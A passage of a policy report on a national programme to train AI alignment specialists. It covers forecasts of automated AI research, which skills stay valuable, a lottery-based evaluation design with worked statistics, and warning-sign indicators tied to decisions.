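OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurement, it already has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reports that people still set the research priorities and had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

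*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. Its authors include academics and people from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects faster progress. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

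These forecasts change quickly. In three months, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that replaces a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August the same group admitted that its original method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what length of task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace programmers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

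*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the opposing case, using data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. In real work, AI completes much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest, and at OpenAI the length of task it completes reliably grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. Some gap is to be expected because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, and the gap doesn't rule out rapid progress on those tasks.

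On the AI Futures forecast, such a system could arrive before the first 48 trainees sit their exams. On OpenAI's schedule, the first group would have been at work for three months when it arrived. If the slow view is right, the trainees could spend their whole careers in roughly the jobs that exist now. A country can't wait to find out which forecast is right, so it should teach skills that are useful in all three cases.

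### Which skills keep their value

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects AI to take over running experiments first. Choosing what to measure should take longer, because there is no clear signal of success to train on. Some jobs also depend on legal authority or access to a particular system, which a more capable model doesn't automatically get.

| Skill | Slow progress | Fast progress |
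|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment code | Useful, with AI tools | Little value |
| Improving a known score | Useful for some years | Agents do it more cheaply |
| Choosing what to measure | Scarce | Scarce until AI can do conceptual work |
| Finding the flaw in a convincing result | Needed to supervise people | Needed even more, to check agents |
| Containing agents and handling incidents | Needed | Needed more, because more agents are in use |
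| Drafting and enforcing rules | Needed | AI can draft, but an official must decide and answer for it |

Fast progress would increase the amount of checking. If a specialist needs half a day to check one of the agents' 150 methods, checking all of them takes 75 working days, although the agents finished in two. She could check the ten highest-ranked in a week, but then she depends on the score that ranked them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the same problem, with agents producing in a few weeks what the paper estimates would take months to review. It also cites a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend over a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

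This fits what the MATS interviewees said about demand moving towards senior people, but it creates a problem for training. People learn to find mistakes by making their own, and AI agents now do much of the work where beginners used to make them. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less AI research, they may lose the expertise to oversee it. Trainees should do some projects without AI tools, even though this takes longer.

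The final exam should change as well. An examiner could give the trainee ten reports written by agents, four of which have a serious flaw, and three days to find the flaws. The examiner should also count the good reports that the trainee rejects, because someone who rejected every report would catch all four flawed ones.

The 19 research posts are the most exposed to automation, so the country fills them last in this timetable. If agents can do most of that work by 2029, the country can hire fewer people to run experiments and more to check them. It should also keep the doctoral intake at three until it knows more, and let students change their topic as the field changes.

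### Measuring the counterfactual effect

The institute should record where every trainee works 12, 24 and 36 months after training, starting with the first group. CyberCorps didn't do this well. To estimate the training's effect, the institute also has to follow similar people who weren't trained.

One way to test the training is to compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off. If the institute admits everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100, someone with 71 is probably much like someone with 69, so a large difference in their later careers is likely to come from the training. The method fails if selectors add a point or two for candidates they like. It also measures the effect only on people near the cut-off.

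A lottery avoids the first problem. The selectors give half of each year's places directly to the strongest applicants and fill the other half at random from about twice as many borderline applicants. Over three years, this gives about 70 lottery winners and 70 losers. Losers can apply again, but they stay in the losing group for the analysis even if they later get in, because removing them would take the most determined people out of that group. Applicants may dislike a lottery, but it is no less fair to them than a selector who can't reliably distinguish a score of 69 from a score of 71.

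Suppose 42 of the 70 winners (60%) hold relevant posts a year after training, compared with 28 of the 70 losers (40%) at the same date. The difference is 20 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 70 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 70) ≈ 0.083

or about 8 points. The 95% range is about 1.96 standard errors on each side, from 4 to 36 points. The programme probably helped, but its effect could be small or very large. The best estimate is that it added 14 people, since 28 of the 42 would have found such posts anyway. Training 70 people costs $4.1 million to $10.2 million, so each added specialist costs about $290,000 to $730,000, three times the cost per trainee placed.

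Even this estimate may be too high, because the ministry approves a fixed number of posts and a winner may take one that a loser would otherwise have got. The programme would then change who has the job without adding a specialist. The institute should also check whether fewer posts stay vacant than before, and whether outside examiners rate the work of new staff more highly than before.

The full result won't be ready by the end of 2029, because people who finish that December reach their 12-month follow-up in December 2030. At the end of 2029 the institute can compare only about 47 people in each group. The standard error is 10 points, so a difference of 20 points would be barely distinguishable from no effect.

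A smaller effect would be almost impossible to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, the institute would need about 390 people in each group, but it trains only 143 in three years. Neighbouring countries that share training could combine their lotteries to get closer to the required size.

### Warning signs

The country can't wait until the end of 2030 to correct mistakes, so it needs figures it can check every few months. The government should agree in advance what decision each figure will lead to.

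| Warning sign | Decision |
|---|---|
| A recruited supervisor hasn't started by the end of March 2027 | Three trainees stop after the foundations stage and get places in the next intake |
| The ministry hasn't approved next year's posts by November | The institute postpones the January intake |
| 23 or fewer of the first 48 trainees take a post | The institute asks the others why, and fixes pay or slow hiring before admitting more |
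| 13 or more of 54 specialists leave in 2028 | The ministry raises pay where people are leaving, starting with supervisors |
| Almost everyone passes the final exam | Outside examiners write a harder one |
| An AI agent passes the alignment exam | The institute rewrites the exam and reviews the unfilled research posts |
| Trainees find fewer planted flaws than the year before | The institute adds projects without AI tools |
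| Doctoral applications rise while expected posts fall | The university holds its intake down, to avoid the cobweb cycle |
| Lottery winners are no likelier than losers to hold posts at the end of 2029 | The government stops expanding the training and spends the money on hiring |

With so few specialists, chance alone can cause false alarms about attrition. At 15% attrition, about eight of 54 specialists leave in a year, but ten or more would leave in over a quarter of years, and 13 or more in only about one year in 20. With a threshold of 13, however, the country would miss a rise in attrition to 25% more than a third of the time. It should therefore ask staff every six months whether they are looking for another job, instead of waiting for them to resign.

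The national auditor, rather than the institute, should publish these figures twice a year, because the institute has an interest in explaining away bad ones. If the government ignores a warning, the responsible minister should have to explain why to parliament in writing.
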